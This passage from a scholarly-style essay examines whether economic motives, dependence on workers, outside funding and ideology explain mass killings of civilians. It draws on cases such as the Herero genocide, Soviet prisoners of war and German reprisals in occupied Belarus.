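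Mass killing can also make a country poor. In their survey *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, Anderton and Brauer (2019) report an estimate that Rwanda's output fell by 58 percent in 1994, the year of its genocide. The economy took 17 years to reach the level it would otherwise have had. Another study they cite found that output per worker fell by about 10 percent after genocides since the Holocaust, and that the loss remained ten years later. These losses come from war, flight and destroyed property as well as the deaths of workers, so they correspond to a mixture of d and βNi in the model. Because killing can lower income, low income after a killing begins is no evidence that low income led to it. Hoeffler criticizes the field for paying too little attention to such reverse effects, and says there is only weak evidence that richer countries are less prone to mass atrocities.

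Agricultural output per worker would be a closer measure of what a rural population's labor is worth. The 2010 draft cites earlier research in which refugee flows were larger in countries where output per worker was low. This fits the model if the refugees were people their government did not mind losing. But poor farmers also have less to stay for when a war begins, and many refugees flee fighting that was not aimed at them.

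An ideal test would compare the threatened group's productivity with that of people who could do the same work. National income measures neither, since a minority can be poor in a rich country or do jobs that nobody else can do in a poor one. The data are therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a group whose work had become worthless while the rest of the country grew rich.

### Diamonds and oil in African wars

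Some of the clearest evidence on resources comes from Chyanda Querido's 2009 study of violence against civilians by African governments, which Hoeffler also summarizes. Governments were more likely to commit such violence in countries with oil, whether on land or offshore, and in countries with alluvial diamonds, which miners can dig from riverbeds with simple tools. They killed more civilians in countries with both diamonds and oil.

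Querido's focus on governments avoids one of Hoeffler's main objections to the tests by Esteban and colleagues, whose data include killings by rebels as well as by governments. Oil production usually requires international companies, which work with governments and stay out of rebel territory. A government could therefore more plausibly gain from killing people who claim a share of the oil than a rebel group could. If rebels committed much of the killing in oil-producing countries, something other than oil revenue would have to explain what they did.

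A government does not have to clear villages to reach offshore oil, so the wish to seize land cannot explain the association there. The model of Esteban and colleagues can explain it, because offshore revenue is still money that a government might have to share.

Hoeffler suggests another explanation. A government at war normally needs civilians to provide money, food and recruits, and it loses this support if it massacres them. Oil revenue lets it pay for the war without them, so it loses much less by killing civilians to weaken the rebels. On this account, oil only removes a reason for restraint. The government's motive is still military, rather than a wish to keep the civilians' share of the oil.

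Both explanations predict more killing in countries with oil, so Querido's results cannot distinguish between them, but evidence about who was killed might. A government that wanted to avoid sharing oil revenue would have reason to attack any large group with a strong political claim to it, even one that had not rebelled, whereas a government that only needed civilian support less would concentrate on places where people were helping the rebels.

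Individuals can also have economic motives for killing. Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau surveyed a densely populated community in northwestern Rwanda before the genocide and later traced what had happened to its people. Only one person in the survey was Tutsi, the group that the genocide's organizers wanted to destroy. Yet about 5 percent of the population was killed, and according to Hoeffler, many of the victims owned more land than others or were regarded as troublemakers. The genocide gave neighbors an opportunity to take land and settle old quarrels. These motives help explain who died in this largely Hutu community once killing had become possible, but not why Rwanda's leaders organized the genocide.

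### Were the killings independent of military goals?

The 2010 draft opens with the claim that mass killings since the Second World War were "usually meticulously planned and independent of military goals." This seems to contradict most research on civilian victimization, including the finding by Valentino and colleagues that mass killing is more likely when guerrillas are strong and have popular support. The abstract of the published 2015 article omits the claim, so it would be unfair to treat it as that article's considered position. The claim still raises the question of whether economic and military explanations conflict.

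The conflict comes partly from definitions. The 2010 draft defines mass killings as killings of many defenseless people outside military action against an avowed enemy's forces. Under this definition, an army that kills villagers during an offensive against guerrillas may not have committed a mass killing. Valentino and colleagues do count such killings. Excluding them makes the remaining mass killings look less military.

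The data also don't exactly match the draft's definition. The draft calls 50,000 deaths the most accepted threshold for a mass killing, but relies mainly on the Task Force's list, which has no minimum death toll. Anderton and Brauer note that much of the literature uses a threshold of 1,000 civilian deaths within some period.

Thresholds also affect who appears to be responsible. The 2010 draft states that governments carry out almost all mass killings and that rebel violence is relatively small in scale, but Hoeffler cites research in which opposition groups in Africa killed more civilians than government forces and militias did. Both can be true if rebels commit many smaller massacres and governments commit most of the very large ones. A theory about a ruling group dividing up national revenue should explain the very large massacres better than the smaller ones.

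Valentino and colleagues studied only wars, so their data exclude killings in peacetime. The 2010 draft gives Cambodia, Stalin's Soviet Union and China during the Cultural Revolution as examples of governments that killed on a vast scale without facing an armed rebellion. These killings are hard to explain as a way of defeating guerrillas. They are also hard to explain with the economic model, since these governments depended heavily on the labor of the people they were killing, and oil and diamonds had little to do with it. Valentino and colleagues also included no economic variables, so their results cannot show that resources were unimportant.

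The economic model explains well one pattern that is harder to explain with military theories. The 2010 draft counts mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of 23 wars between states. Citizens of one country share a government budget, so killing some of them leaves more for the others, which is normally not true of killing foreigners. But the choice of years favors the model, because starting in 1960 leaves out the Korean War, as the draft acknowledges, and both world wars. The model would not have predicted the starvation and bombing of foreign civilians in those wars.

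Mass killing also remains closely tied to war. Hoeffler reports that about 93 percent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 occurred during periods of civil war. She argues that, in many cases, attackers killed civilians for strategic and economic reasons and observers later interpreted the result as an attempt to destroy a group. War also gives a government secrecy and an excuse, so the overlap does not prove a military motive. But given the overlap, "independent of military goals" is too strong a description of the usual case.

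The two motives are not really separate in the model. The ruling group kills people because they might win a war and take the rents, and it would have no need to buy them off if they could not fight. An officer who called these people a security threat would be describing the same danger. The early genocide scholars whom Anderton and Brauer discuss likewise listed goals that leaders pursued together, including removing a threat, strengthening their position in a war and acquiring land or other resources.

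The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after a rebellion is defeated. If a government kills civilians only to deprive guerrillas of food and information, it has no reason to continue once the guerrillas are gone. If it wants to avoid sharing the country's wealth, it can most easily get rid of the people who claim a share once it has won. Esteban and colleagues write in their 2016 chapter that mass killings typically happen at the end of civil wars, which favors the economic explanation. But yearly data can't settle the matter, because the last battles and the first months after them often fall in the same year. Researchers would need to know whether the killing continued after the rebels surrendered their weapons, and whether the victims were the people who had helped the rebels or those with the strongest claim to the wealth.

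## Cases in which the need for workers did or did not save people

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the army kept killing people after it had beaten the rebels, even though the governor had warned that the colony needed them as workers. The case is an unusually direct test of the economic argument, because officials debated the value of people's labor while deciding whether to let them live. German leaders had similar debates during the Second World War about Soviet prisoners and Jewish workers, with different results.

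### The Herero and Nama, 1904–08

The Herero, a cattle-herding people, rose against German rule on January 12, 1904, after years in which settlers and traders had cheated them and taken their land. They killed 123 Germans in their first raids but, on their leaders' orders, spared women, children and missionaries (Zimmerer, 2024, *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*). Settlers began calling for the Herero's annihilation. On February 23 the governor, Theodor Leutwein, warned Berlin that Germany could not simply exterminate a nation of 60,000 to 70,000 people, and that it needed them as "small-scale cattle breeders and particularly as labourers".

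Leutwein wanted to destroy the Herero's political organization and confine them to reservations with barely enough land. Zimmerer's *Planning Frenzy* (2024) describes how colonial officials had been drafting pass laws and forced-labor rules since the 1890s. Leutwein also favored forced labor but had not imposed it, mainly because he had too few troops.

Berlin gave the military command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who arrived in June. When Leutwein repeated that the colony would need Herero labor, Trotha replied that South West Africa was supposed to be a white settler colony, so whites should do the work themselves.

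On August 11 the Germans defeated the Herero at the Waterberg, but most of the Herero broke out and fled into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless semidesert. German troops drove them farther in and occupied the waterholes along its edge, and thousands died of thirst. On October 2 Trotha proclaimed that his troops would shoot any Herero found in the colony, armed or not, and would no longer take in women and children. He told his soldiers to fire over the heads of the women and children to drive them back into the desert. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff that Leutwein and others with long experience in the colony considered the Herero essential as workers. Trotha completely disagreed and believed that "the nation as such must be destroyed".

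Historians dispute how early Trotha decided to exterminate the Herero. Isabel Hull argues that the extermination grew out of the German army's habit of seeking total victory and its frustration when the Herero escaped. Zimmerer answers that Trotha had this aim before the battle, citing his exchange with Leutwein. The exchange shows that Trotha had heard and rejected the labor argument before the Herero escaped at the Waterberg. It is weaker evidence that he had already decided to kill them all, since a general who wanted white workers could also have planned to expel the Herero.

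Kaiser Wilhelm II canceled the order in December 1904. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow had urged him to, partly because the colony needed African workers and partly out of Christian principle and concern for Germany's reputation abroad. Zimmerer thinks military failure mattered most. Typhus and malaria had spread among the troops, who could not watch the whole edge of the desert, and another people, the Nama, had risen in the south. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, wrote in November that one could agree with Trotha's intentions but Trotha lacked the power to carry them out.

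The need for labor had more influence from January 1905, when Bülow ordered the army to put surrendering Herero in concentration camps and make them work. The army hired prisoners out to farmers and firms, and held 13,216 Herero by the end of the year, according to *The angel of death has descended violently among them* (Erichsen 2005). In June 1905, 165 of the 967 prisoners at Swakopmund died, about one in six. The army recorded 7,682 deaths in the camps between October 1904 and March 1907, which Zimmerer estimates was 30 to 50 percent of everyone it interned.

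Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, conceded in July 1905 that so many deaths were an economic loss, but he wrote that the prisoners' suffering would discourage rebellion for generations.

The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz, where the army sent about 1,700 Nama in September 1906. It put almost 500 of the men to work blasting rock for a quay. So many soon fell sick or died that the work had to stop. About 187 Nama died there each month in late 1906, according to official figures that Erichsen considers too low. Another 92 Herero died each month building a railway inland from Lüderitz. The colony wanted both the quay and the railway, but the people running the projects had not paid for these workers and may have expected the army to bring more, so they had less to lose from a death than a slave owner would have.

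Deaths fell sharply after April 1907, when a new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, moved the camp to the mainland. He did so because he had promised some of these prisoners better treatment when they surrendered, and felt that the camp dishonored him as an officer. The need for workers to build a quay had not reduced the deaths.

By the end of the war, perhaps 80 percent of the Herero and half of the Nama were dead. *The Herero genocide* (Gewald, 2003) notes that most of the Herero who remained in the colony were women and children who had survived the camps as forced laborers. Germany officially recognized the killings as genocide in 2021, according to *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* from German History in Documents and Images.

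Leutwein had been right that the colony needed African workers. After seizing nearly all Herero and Nama land, the colony made work compulsory for Africans in 1907, but it never had enough workers. In 1911 about 23,000 African men were working, and officials thought they needed 15,000 more. The white workforce Trotha had imagined did not come either, as only about 15,000 whites had settled there by 1915. The colony's need for labor did little to protect the Herero in 1904, because Trotha was in command and believed that whites would do the work.

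### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and had captured about 3.4 million Soviet soldiers by February 1942. Roughly two million of them had died by then, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. By the end of the war, about 57 percent of Soviet prisoners had died (3.3 million of 5.7 million). The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* compares this with a death rate of 3.6 percent among British and American prisoners and calls the Soviet deaths deliberate policy.

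German planners at first saw Soviet prisoners as a burden on the food supply. They meant to feed the army from Soviet farmland, and expected tens of millions of Soviet people to starve as a result. They also expected to win within months and send German soldiers back to the factories, so they saw little use for Soviet labor. Nazi leaders considered the prisoners racially inferior and politically dangerous, and had no plans to bring them to Germany.

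By October 1941 the war was clearly going to last longer, and German industry was short of workers. The leadership decided to use Soviet prisoners after all. Yet the army cut rations in its eastern camps that same month, and the death rate rose:

| Period | Deaths of Soviet prisoners | Average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | | almost 5,000 a day |
| November and December 1941 | about 400,000 | about 6,600 a day |
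| June 1941 to February 1942 | about 2 million | about 250,000 a month |
| March 1942 to May 1945 | about 1.3 million | about 33,000 a month |

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum gives the October figure, and the other averages follow from the totals.

One reason for the delay was that the army wanted workers without giving up food. In November, Quartermaster General Eduard Wagner told senior staff officers that prisoners in the camps who did not work would have to starve. Many could not work because the army had already starved them. The high command told employers in a December leaflet, translated in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*, that nearly all the prisoners were severely malnourished and must recover before they could work normally. It would not raise the ration, but it recommended splitting the hot meal in two, heating the barracks and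 drying wet clothes so that the men would get more benefit from the same food. Some camp commanders and businesses refused to do even this for people they regarded as racial enemies.

In January 1942 Hitler authorized better treatment and slightly larger rations for Soviet prisoners of war. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor*, this contained the enormous death rate. Average monthly deaths after February were about an eighth of what they had been, but there were also far fewer prisoners left that spring, so shares are a better comparison. About 59 percent of the men captured by February 1942 had died by then. Over the more than three years that followed, about 35 percent of the survivors and later captives died.

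The demand for labor probably explains part of this improvement. But spring also brought warmer weather, and an unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare points out that so many men had died that the same meager supplies went further among the rest. According to the article, the prisoners first received food rations comparable to those of other Allied prisoners in July 1944. Death rates rose sharply again in 1943 and 1944, as hungry and sick men did heavy work in mines, in fields and on roads. NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Soviet prisoners of war* attributes more than a million deaths to hard labor.

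Still, the reversal shows that economic need could change the policy of even a fanatical government. The army had let prisoners starve when it thought it would not need their labor, and fed them a little more when it found that it did. By then two million men had died, and forced labor went on to kill many of the survivors.

### Jewish workers during a labor shortage

In 1942, while Germany was trying to get Soviet prisoners fit for work, the SS murdered millions of Jews in occupied Poland. Many of them had been working for the German war economy.

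Surviving documents show that officials raised the conflict between killing Jews and using their labor, and that their superiors usually decided in favor of killing. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in arms plants. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should in principle play no part.

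In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in occupied central Poland, protested against the deportation of Jews, who made up about 300,000 of the region's million or so industrial workers. He asked the SS to delay the deportations until he could train replacements. He soon lost his post. In October Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed to keep some Jewish arms workers in camps under SS control, but wrote that they too would one day disappear, as Hitler wished.

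The need for labor did save some people for a time. The ghetto in Łódź made uniforms and other goods for the German army and lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. Its Jewish leader, Chaim Rumkowski, had based his whole strategy on making its workers indispensable. But in September 1942 the Germans took more than 15,000 people from the ghetto, mostly children, the old and the sick, and murdered them at the Chełmno death camp. In August 1944 they sent most of the remaining workers to Auschwitz.

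Buggeln and Wildt write in *Arbeit im Nationalsozialismus* (2014) that "ability to work" meant life or death for Jews and prisoners of war. At Auschwitz, SS doctors sent people they judged fit to the labor camp and most others straight to the gas chambers. The SS killed about three quarters of the roughly 430,000 Jews whom Hungary deported in the spring and summer of 1944 on arrival, although Germany was by then desperate for workers. The need for labor is an economic reason to keep workers alive, but not their parents or small children, unless killing them would make the workers useless.

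Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued in 1991 that economic planning had contributed to the genocide. Young economists and administrators in the occupied East regarded the region as overpopulated and Jews as a surplus population that stood in the way of modernization. Herbert (1993), in *Labour and extermination*, argues instead that worldview came before economic interest in Nazi policy toward Jews. Officials put Jews to work where it suited them, but treated this as a temporary exception to the aim of killing all Jews.

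The documents on skilled workers support Herbert's view. If the regime had killed Jews mainly because they were an economic burden, it should have been most willing to spare those whom the army called indispensable. But in November 1943, after revolts at other camps made it fear more resistance, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in labor camps around Lublin within two days. Aly and Heim's evidence helps explain why so many administrators with little interest in racial theory cooperated. Officials in Poland also wanted fewer people to feed during the food shortage of 1942, so there were economic reasons both to kill Jews and to keep them alive as workers.

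The availability of replacements makes this case a somewhat weaker test of whether the need for workers saves people. German authorities brought well over a million Soviet civilians to Germany in 1942, and they could put Poles into jobs that Jews had held. A country can be short of labor overall and still consider one group dispensable. But Gienanth had asked only for time to train replacements, and the SS was unwilling to wait even that long, which is hard to explain economically.

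### Taking land with or without its people

Trotha's idea of a colony where whites did their own work resembles what the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe later called the "logic of elimination". In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), Wolfe argued that settlers who want land and have little use for the labor of the people already living there tend to get rid of them.

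Wolfe's main example is the difference between how the United States treated Black people and Native Americans. Slave owners wanted Black people's labor and grew richer when enslaved people had children, while settlers wanted Native Americans' land, which any Native American might claim. Wolfe saw the same difference in racial classification. Americans came to class anyone with a known African ancestor as Black, which kept the exploited group large, but tended to treat people of mixed Native descent as no longer really Native, which reduced the number of claimants. He counted such absorption as elimination, along with killing, expulsion, taking children from their families and breaking up tribal land into private plots. He thought settler colonialism always tends toward elimination in this sense, but not always toward genocide.

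Zimmerer quotes a contributor to the Australian newspaper *The Queenslander* who in 1880 called Aboriginal people "a useless race" and asked why their suffering should matter. But their supposed uselessness alone gave nobody a reason to shoot them. Zimmerer also quotes an 1889 account of a landholder who shot Aboriginal men as cattle killers, women for giving birth to cattle killers, and children because they would become cattle killers. He shot them to protect his herds, and he had no need of them.

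After conquering neighboring Messenia, ancient Sparta took the land and kept the inhabitants as helots, unfree farmers who had to hand over much of their harvest. Spartan citizens trained for war and did not farm, so they depended on the helots for food, but they also feared them. According to Aristotle, Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that citizens could kill them without religious guilt. Thucydides writes that the Spartans once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward, picked out about 2,000, and secretly killed them. Some historians doubt the story, but the motive is plausible, because Sparta needed a large class of farmers but could do without the boldest of them. After helot rebels held out on a mountain for years in the 460s BC, Sparta let them leave on condition that they never return.

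The main objection to Wolfe is that many settlers wanted both land and labor. The historian Robin Kelley made this point in *The Rest of Us* (2017), arguing that Wolfe's account leaves out much of Africa. In South Africa, whites took most of the land and then depended on Africans to work it and dig the mines. Leutwein wanted something similar for South West Africa, and the colony adopted it after 1907. Wolfe's argument probably works best where settlers have enough people to do the work themselves, or believe they soon will.

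Using people's labor did not reliably stop settlers from killing them. An 1850 California law let whites force Native people to work for them, and in the same years militias and settlers killed thousands. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that the state's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 by 1870, partly because of disease and hunger.

Wolfe's theory is also hard to test because he defines elimination so broadly. If both massacre and intermarriage count, nearly anything that happens to a conquered people will seem to confirm it. The difference between the two matters most in explaining who lives and who dies. By 1900 the United States had taken most Native land and had little economic use for the people on its reservations. It pressed them hard to give up their languages and customs, but the large massacres had ended, and the Native population, about 237,000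 in that year's census, grew over the following century. Britain did not need Boer children's labor either, but it tried to improve their camps under public criticism.

The need for labor has therefore protected some people, but not reliably. It sometimes slowed killing, usually because rulers used the victims as forced laborers, and it gave the least protection to those too young, old or sick to work. People whose labor nobody needed also often survived, if their rulers had no other strong reason to kill them or had another reason to spare them.

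## Armed groups that do not depend on local civilians

Leutwein and Trotha argued over whether their colony needed the Herero's work. Many armed groups, however, need little from local civilians because someone outside the war zone pays or supplies them. A rebel army with a foreign sponsor, or an occupying army supplied by rail from home, is the closest human comparison to a faction that needs nothing from the people around it.

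Like oil revenue, outside supplies reduce what a group loses when civilians it has abused stop providing food, money, recruits and information. Suppose two groups each use 100 tons of food a month, and a massacre would halve what nearby villagers provide. A group that gets 80 tons from villagers would lose 40, while one that gets 20 would lose 10.

An armed group's need for civilians does not always protect them, because the group can take food at gunpoint and kidnap recruits. *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?* (Wood 2014) cites a survey of former fighters of the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group in Sierra Leone, in which only about 12 percent had joined voluntarily. A group that needed no recruits would have had no reason to kidnap people to fight for it.

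### Rich and poor rebellions

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared four rebel organizations. The National Resistance Army in Uganda started with few weapons and little money, and relied on villagers. RENAMO in Mozambique had the backing of Rhodesia and later South Africa. Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, also started poor, but its regional committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley, which Weinstein treated as a separate organization, could draw money from the cocaine trade. Weinstein found that the two organizations that started poor chose their victims more selectively than RENAMO and the Huallaga committee did.

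Weinstein's explanation is largely about who joins. A poor group can offer recruits only the hope of a better future, so it attracts people who believe in the cause and accept discipline. A group with money attracts people who want quick rewards, and its commanders have trouble controlling them. Hoeffler notes that many groups of believers change over time as people with weaker convictions join. On Weinstein's account, outside money therefore leads to abuse both by reducing the need for local support and by bringing in looters. An army of machines would not recruit looters, so only the first effect would apply to it.

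Shining Path still killed many people. In April 1983 it murdered 69 people in and around the town of Lucanamarca, and Peru's truth commission later blamed the group for more than half of the deaths reported to it. Weinstein's worldwide statistics measure combat deaths rather than civilians killed by rebels, so they do not settle the question.

Groups also do not get their sponsors at random. Rebels whom villagers dislike have more reason to look for money abroad, so that dislike could explain both their sponsorship and their brutality. Rhodesia's intelligence service helped create RENAMO to destabilize Mozambique, so it had little reason to object to terror.

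### Trains and reprisals in German-occupied Belarus

A better test would follow one army while its outside supplies rose and fell. *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence* (Zhukov 2017) comes close by studying German-occupied Belarus, where Soviet partisans derailed thousands of trains between 1941 and 1944. German troops got fuel, ammunition and equipment by rail, and took food, shelter and labor from the local population. They also burned thousands of villages in reprisals. After one operation in 1943, an SS unit reported 492 rifles collected from 4,500 dead, so most of the victims were probably unarmed.

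The reprisals were much worse in some places than in others. In Liozno district the Germans destroyed 210 villages and killed 8,097 people, while in Stowbtsy, a district with similar terrain and a similar position on the railway, they destroyed 12 villages and killed 349. Zhukov used archives to place derailments, attacks on German garrisons and reprisals in 192 districts, month by month. The averages for people killed in each district are:

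| What partisans did | Killed in the month before | Killed in the month after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.6 | 31.5 |
| Derailed trains only | 65.4 | 42.9 |
| Destroyed garrisons only | 97.1 | 260.7 |
| Both | 108.6 | 296.6 |

Killing fell by about a third after derailments, although it was still higher than in districts where partisans had done nothing. But derailments tended to follow unusually violent months, so killing might have fallen anyway.

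Zhukov therefore ran regressions that adjusted for factors such as earlier reprisals, distance from the front and the size of the prewar Jewish population. Districts where partisans only sabotaged railways had 69 percent fewer killings in the following month than districts where they only attacked garrisons, partly because attacks on garrisons made the Germans more violent. A different model separated the two effects, giving less weight to sabotage that was likely because of battles at the front. In that model, sabotage reduced killings by 45 percent, and attacks on garrisons increased them by 136 percent. The estimate for garrison attacks is less certain (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 79 to 211), partly because partisans destroyed few garrisons.

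The third test used Operation Rail War, in August 1943, when partisans derailed 1,286 trains during the Battle of Kursk. Headquarters in Moscow chose which stretches of railway to attack based on their importance to the front, which was hundreds of kilometers away, and did not formally consider the danger to villagers. Zhukov paired 507 villages near the sabotage with similar villages in the same districts. Over the next three months, the villages near the sabotage had, on average, about seven fewer deaths than if killings there had changed as they did in the paired villages.

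The two groups of villages were not perfectly matched. Those near the sabotage had lost about five people each in the three months before the operation, and the others about one. Deaths near the sabotage could fall by at most about five per village, so a gap of seven means that killing also rose in the comparison villages. The Germans may have moved some reprisals from one village to another. Zhukov doubts this, and such shifts within a district would not explain the results for whole districts. Killing was also rising across Belarus that autumn, which could account for the increase in the comparison villages.

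### Why sabotage may have saved lives

Zhukov gives two reasons why killing would fall after sabotage. Troops who were short of fuel and ammunition, or who had to guard the railway, could carry out fewer reprisals. In the second half of 1942, about a tenth of German ground troops on the Eastern Front were protecting supply lines. The Germans also needed the forced labor of villagers to repair the track, cut timber and clear the forest beside the line.

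Only the second reason concerns dependence on civilians, and the data do not clearly separate it from the first. The comparison of villages within the same district slightly favors the second, since a fuel shortage should have protected all villages in a district about equally. Zhukov also finds that living near a railway did not by itself make people safer. The Germans killed more people near the main junctions, and living near the railway seems to have protected villagers only after partisans had damaged it.

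Johann-Georg Richert, who had commanded a German security division, described one such decision to a war crimes tribunal in Minsk in 1946. After partisans destroyed the station at Slavnoe in August 1942, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge told him of orders to burn all the villages along 137 kilometers of railway. Richert said he objected that the army would have nowhere to house its troops, that the villagers would join the partisans, and that "we needed that population to clear the railroad tracks." Kluge persuaded the high command to spare the villages, but soldiers still shot 100 people, some of whom had nothing to do with the attack. As a defendant, Richert had reason to present himself as a moderate, but his account is consistent with Kluge's protests against such reprisals elsewhere.

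Other German forces were less restrained. The air force, which depended less on railways, followed Hermann Göring's orders to burn villages near derailments. The SS killing squads were similarly harsh because their main task was to kill civilians. The army's need for workers changed what it did in some places, but the occupation still killed at least 1.6 million Belarusian civilians.

Zhukov (2016), in *On the Logistics of Violence*, generalizes the argument. He proposes that violence against civilians should be worse where an armed force can easily bring in supplies, and should fall as poor roads or sabotage make this harder. He examines this with data on 58 low-intensity conflicts. An armed force can bring in food and fuel by train, but it still has to get most of its information about who is helping the enemy from people who live nearby.

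### What foreign sponsors will tolerate

A group that no longer needs villagers may depend heavily on whoever pays it. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* that money from a foreign government greatly reduces rebels' need to win over civilians. They compare the sponsor to an employer who cannot fully supervise an employee. Some sponsors do not mind atrocities, but democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies are more likely to object, and can threaten to stop paying. Rebels with several sponsors may be harder to control than rebels with one, because if a sponsor withdraws they can turn to another.

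Salehyan and colleagues tested this with data on foreign support and deliberate killings of civilians, and found that rebels with democratic sponsors tended to commit less abuse. Democracies may choose rebels who were already less brutal, so the result does not show how much their supervision reduces abuse.

A democratic sponsor can also evade its own voters. The Contras, whom the United States paid to fight Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, attacked clinics and farming cooperatives. Congress banned military aid to them in 1984, but officials in the Reagan administration secretly kept them supplied. People in the sponsoring country who disapprove of such attacks can protect civilians only if they can find out what is happening and cut off the money.

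### Strong rebels and weak ones

Outside support could reduce rebels' need to attack civilians if it makes them stronger. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, argues that weak groups use terror because they have little else to offer, while a strong group can win villagers' cooperation with less violence by protecting them and providing services. In the data, stronger rebels did kill fewer civilians than weaker ones. When governments killed indiscriminately, weak rebels sharply increased their own killing, while strong rebels reduced theirs, perhaps because frightened villagers came to them for protection.

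Wood returned to the question in 2014 with data on more than 160 rebel groups from 1989 to 2009, measuring strength by the number of rebel troops for each government soldier. This time strength alone had no clear effect. Its effect depended on where the rebels got their support:

- As groups with a large pool of potential local supporters grew stronger, they killed fewer civilians than groups without one, but the difference was clear only once they had about half as many troops as the government.
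- Groups with foreign sponsors killed more than groups without them, and this difference became clear at about 18 percent of the government's troop numbers, close to the average for the sample.

Money from drugs, diamonds and similar goods had no significant effect, which does not fit well with the idea that any income from outside the local population leads to abuse. The estimates were very imprecise, so there may still be an effect. The idea also does not easily explain why very weak groups with many potential supporters killed more civilians than weak groups without them. Wood suggests that such groups could not turn sympathy into recruits and may have treated reluctant villagers as traitors.

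These results make it unlikely that armed groups with outside supplies simply stop terrorizing civilians and treat them generously. A well-armed group has less need to extort food from civilians but is better able to kill them. Civilians are safest when the group's strength comes from them.

### Needing people's work and needing their approval

Rebel groups often hope to govern the same villagers who feed them. A group that spares these villagers may want their grain, their political support or both, and most of these studies cannot separate these motives. Wood's measure of potential local support, for instance, includes both people who might provide food or recruits and people who merely sympathize.

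Armed groups that do not need civilians' labor may still need public or foreign approval. Stanton's *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016) looked for massacres, the burning of homes or crops, deliberate bombing of civilians, and forced expulsion in civil wars from 1989 to 2010. About 42 percent of 103 rebel groups and 49 percent of governments did none of these. Stanton argues that governments and rebels hold back when they need support from a broad public at home or from foreign governments and institutions. Rebels fighting a dictatorship especially need foreign help, because a dictator can ignore public anger.

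Indonesia's war in the province of Aceh offers a rough way to separate the two kinds of dependence. Under the dictator Suharto, soldiers shot Acehnese civilians and left their bodies in public as a warning. After he fell in 1998, the new civilian leaders tried to rein in the army and negotiate. The government earned money from Aceh's natural gas both before and after his fall, and nothing suggests that it began to need Acehnese workers. But its leaders now had to please different people. The change was incomplete, since the government declared martial law in Aceh in 2003 and the army again killed civilians there.

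Turkey's campaign against Kurdish rebels in the 1990s is further evidence of this. The army destroyed villages it suspected of helping the rebels, so it clearly was not preserving the villagers' crops or labor. But according to Stanton, it moved the inhabitants out first, often abusing them in the process, and killed comparatively few.

An armed group that needs the approval of some civilians may still attack others. The Kurdistan Workers' Party wanted the support of Turkey's Kurds, but in June 1993 its leader threatened the country's tourist industry, and bombs in the resort of Antalya soon wounded 26 people. Stanton argues that such attacks appeal to rebels fighting democratic governments, because frightened voters may demand concessions. The public a group has to please may care little about the enemy's civilians, like the voters in Downes's account of democracies at war.

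The effects of depending on local civilians for supplies and for votes are hardest to separate in foreign occupations. Zhukov reports that since 1945, governments have forcibly resettled civilians in 47 percent of campaigns against uprisings by occupied peoples, compared with 28 percent of domestic civil wars. The difference could arise because an occupying army gets much of its food and equipment from home, or because its leaders do not need local people's votes.

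Belarus is the best evidence that an army's need for labor can protect civilians even when the army does not care about their opinion of it. Even there, Richert worried about villagers joining the partisans, and in 1943 Kluge argued that Germany had to win the population's cooperation. An army's need for approval probably protects more people than its need for labor when it seeks approval from a broad audience, since that protection can cover children and others who cannot work.

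### Fighters, informers and enemies

Every group in these studies still needed human fighters, and none was fully independent of the people around it. The fighters had to eat, and their commanders had to recruit them and persuade or force them to kill. Zhukov notes that soldiers recruited locally may be reluctant to attack their neighbors, so governments often send units from other regions, which need more supplies from outside. The Germans in Belarus used local police and informers even while they burned villages.

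The civilians also had some power, because Belarusian partisans got most of their food and shelter from villages. This gave the Germans the usual reason to attack people who supported guerrillas, and outside supplies made it easier for them to do so. The studies are therefore much better evidence about what happens when an armed group stops needing civilians who can still help its enemy than about what would happen if those civilians could no longer help anyone.

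## Ideology and revenge

Leaders sometimes misjudge whether civilians are helping an enemy. Most strategic and economic explanations start from a government that already faces a threat and focus on what it would gain by killing. Critics object that why the government sees a threat is what most needs explaining. Guatemala's army killed Maya villagers after exaggerating their ties to the guerrillas, and the Ottoman government destroyed Armenian communities that had no contact with Russia.

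### Ideology as a view of who is dangerous

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) agrees with Valentino that leaders choose mass killing as a strategy, but he doubts that every ruthless government in the same position would choose it. He defines an ideology as a distinctive political worldview that people use to interpret politics and decide what to do. By this definition, even generals who think of themselves as purely practical have an ideology.

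Leader Maynard argues that the most important ideas behind the killing of civilians are extreme versions of ordinary ones about national security. He lists six: that certain civilians are a threat, that they are guilty of serious crimes, that they do not belong to the nation, that killing them is a soldierly duty, that it will bring great benefits, and that there is no alternative. Earlier scholars of ideology and genocide looked instead for people who hated the victims or wanted to build a racial or communist utopia. Other scholars found few such people among the killers and concluded that ideology mattered little.

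The claims about threat, benefits and alternatives are claims of fact, so someone could believe them without hating anybody. They can also spread quickly. Leader Maynard notes that people's values change slowly but their beliefs about the world can change fast, so a sudden turn to violence is more likely to come from new beliefs about the victims than from new values.

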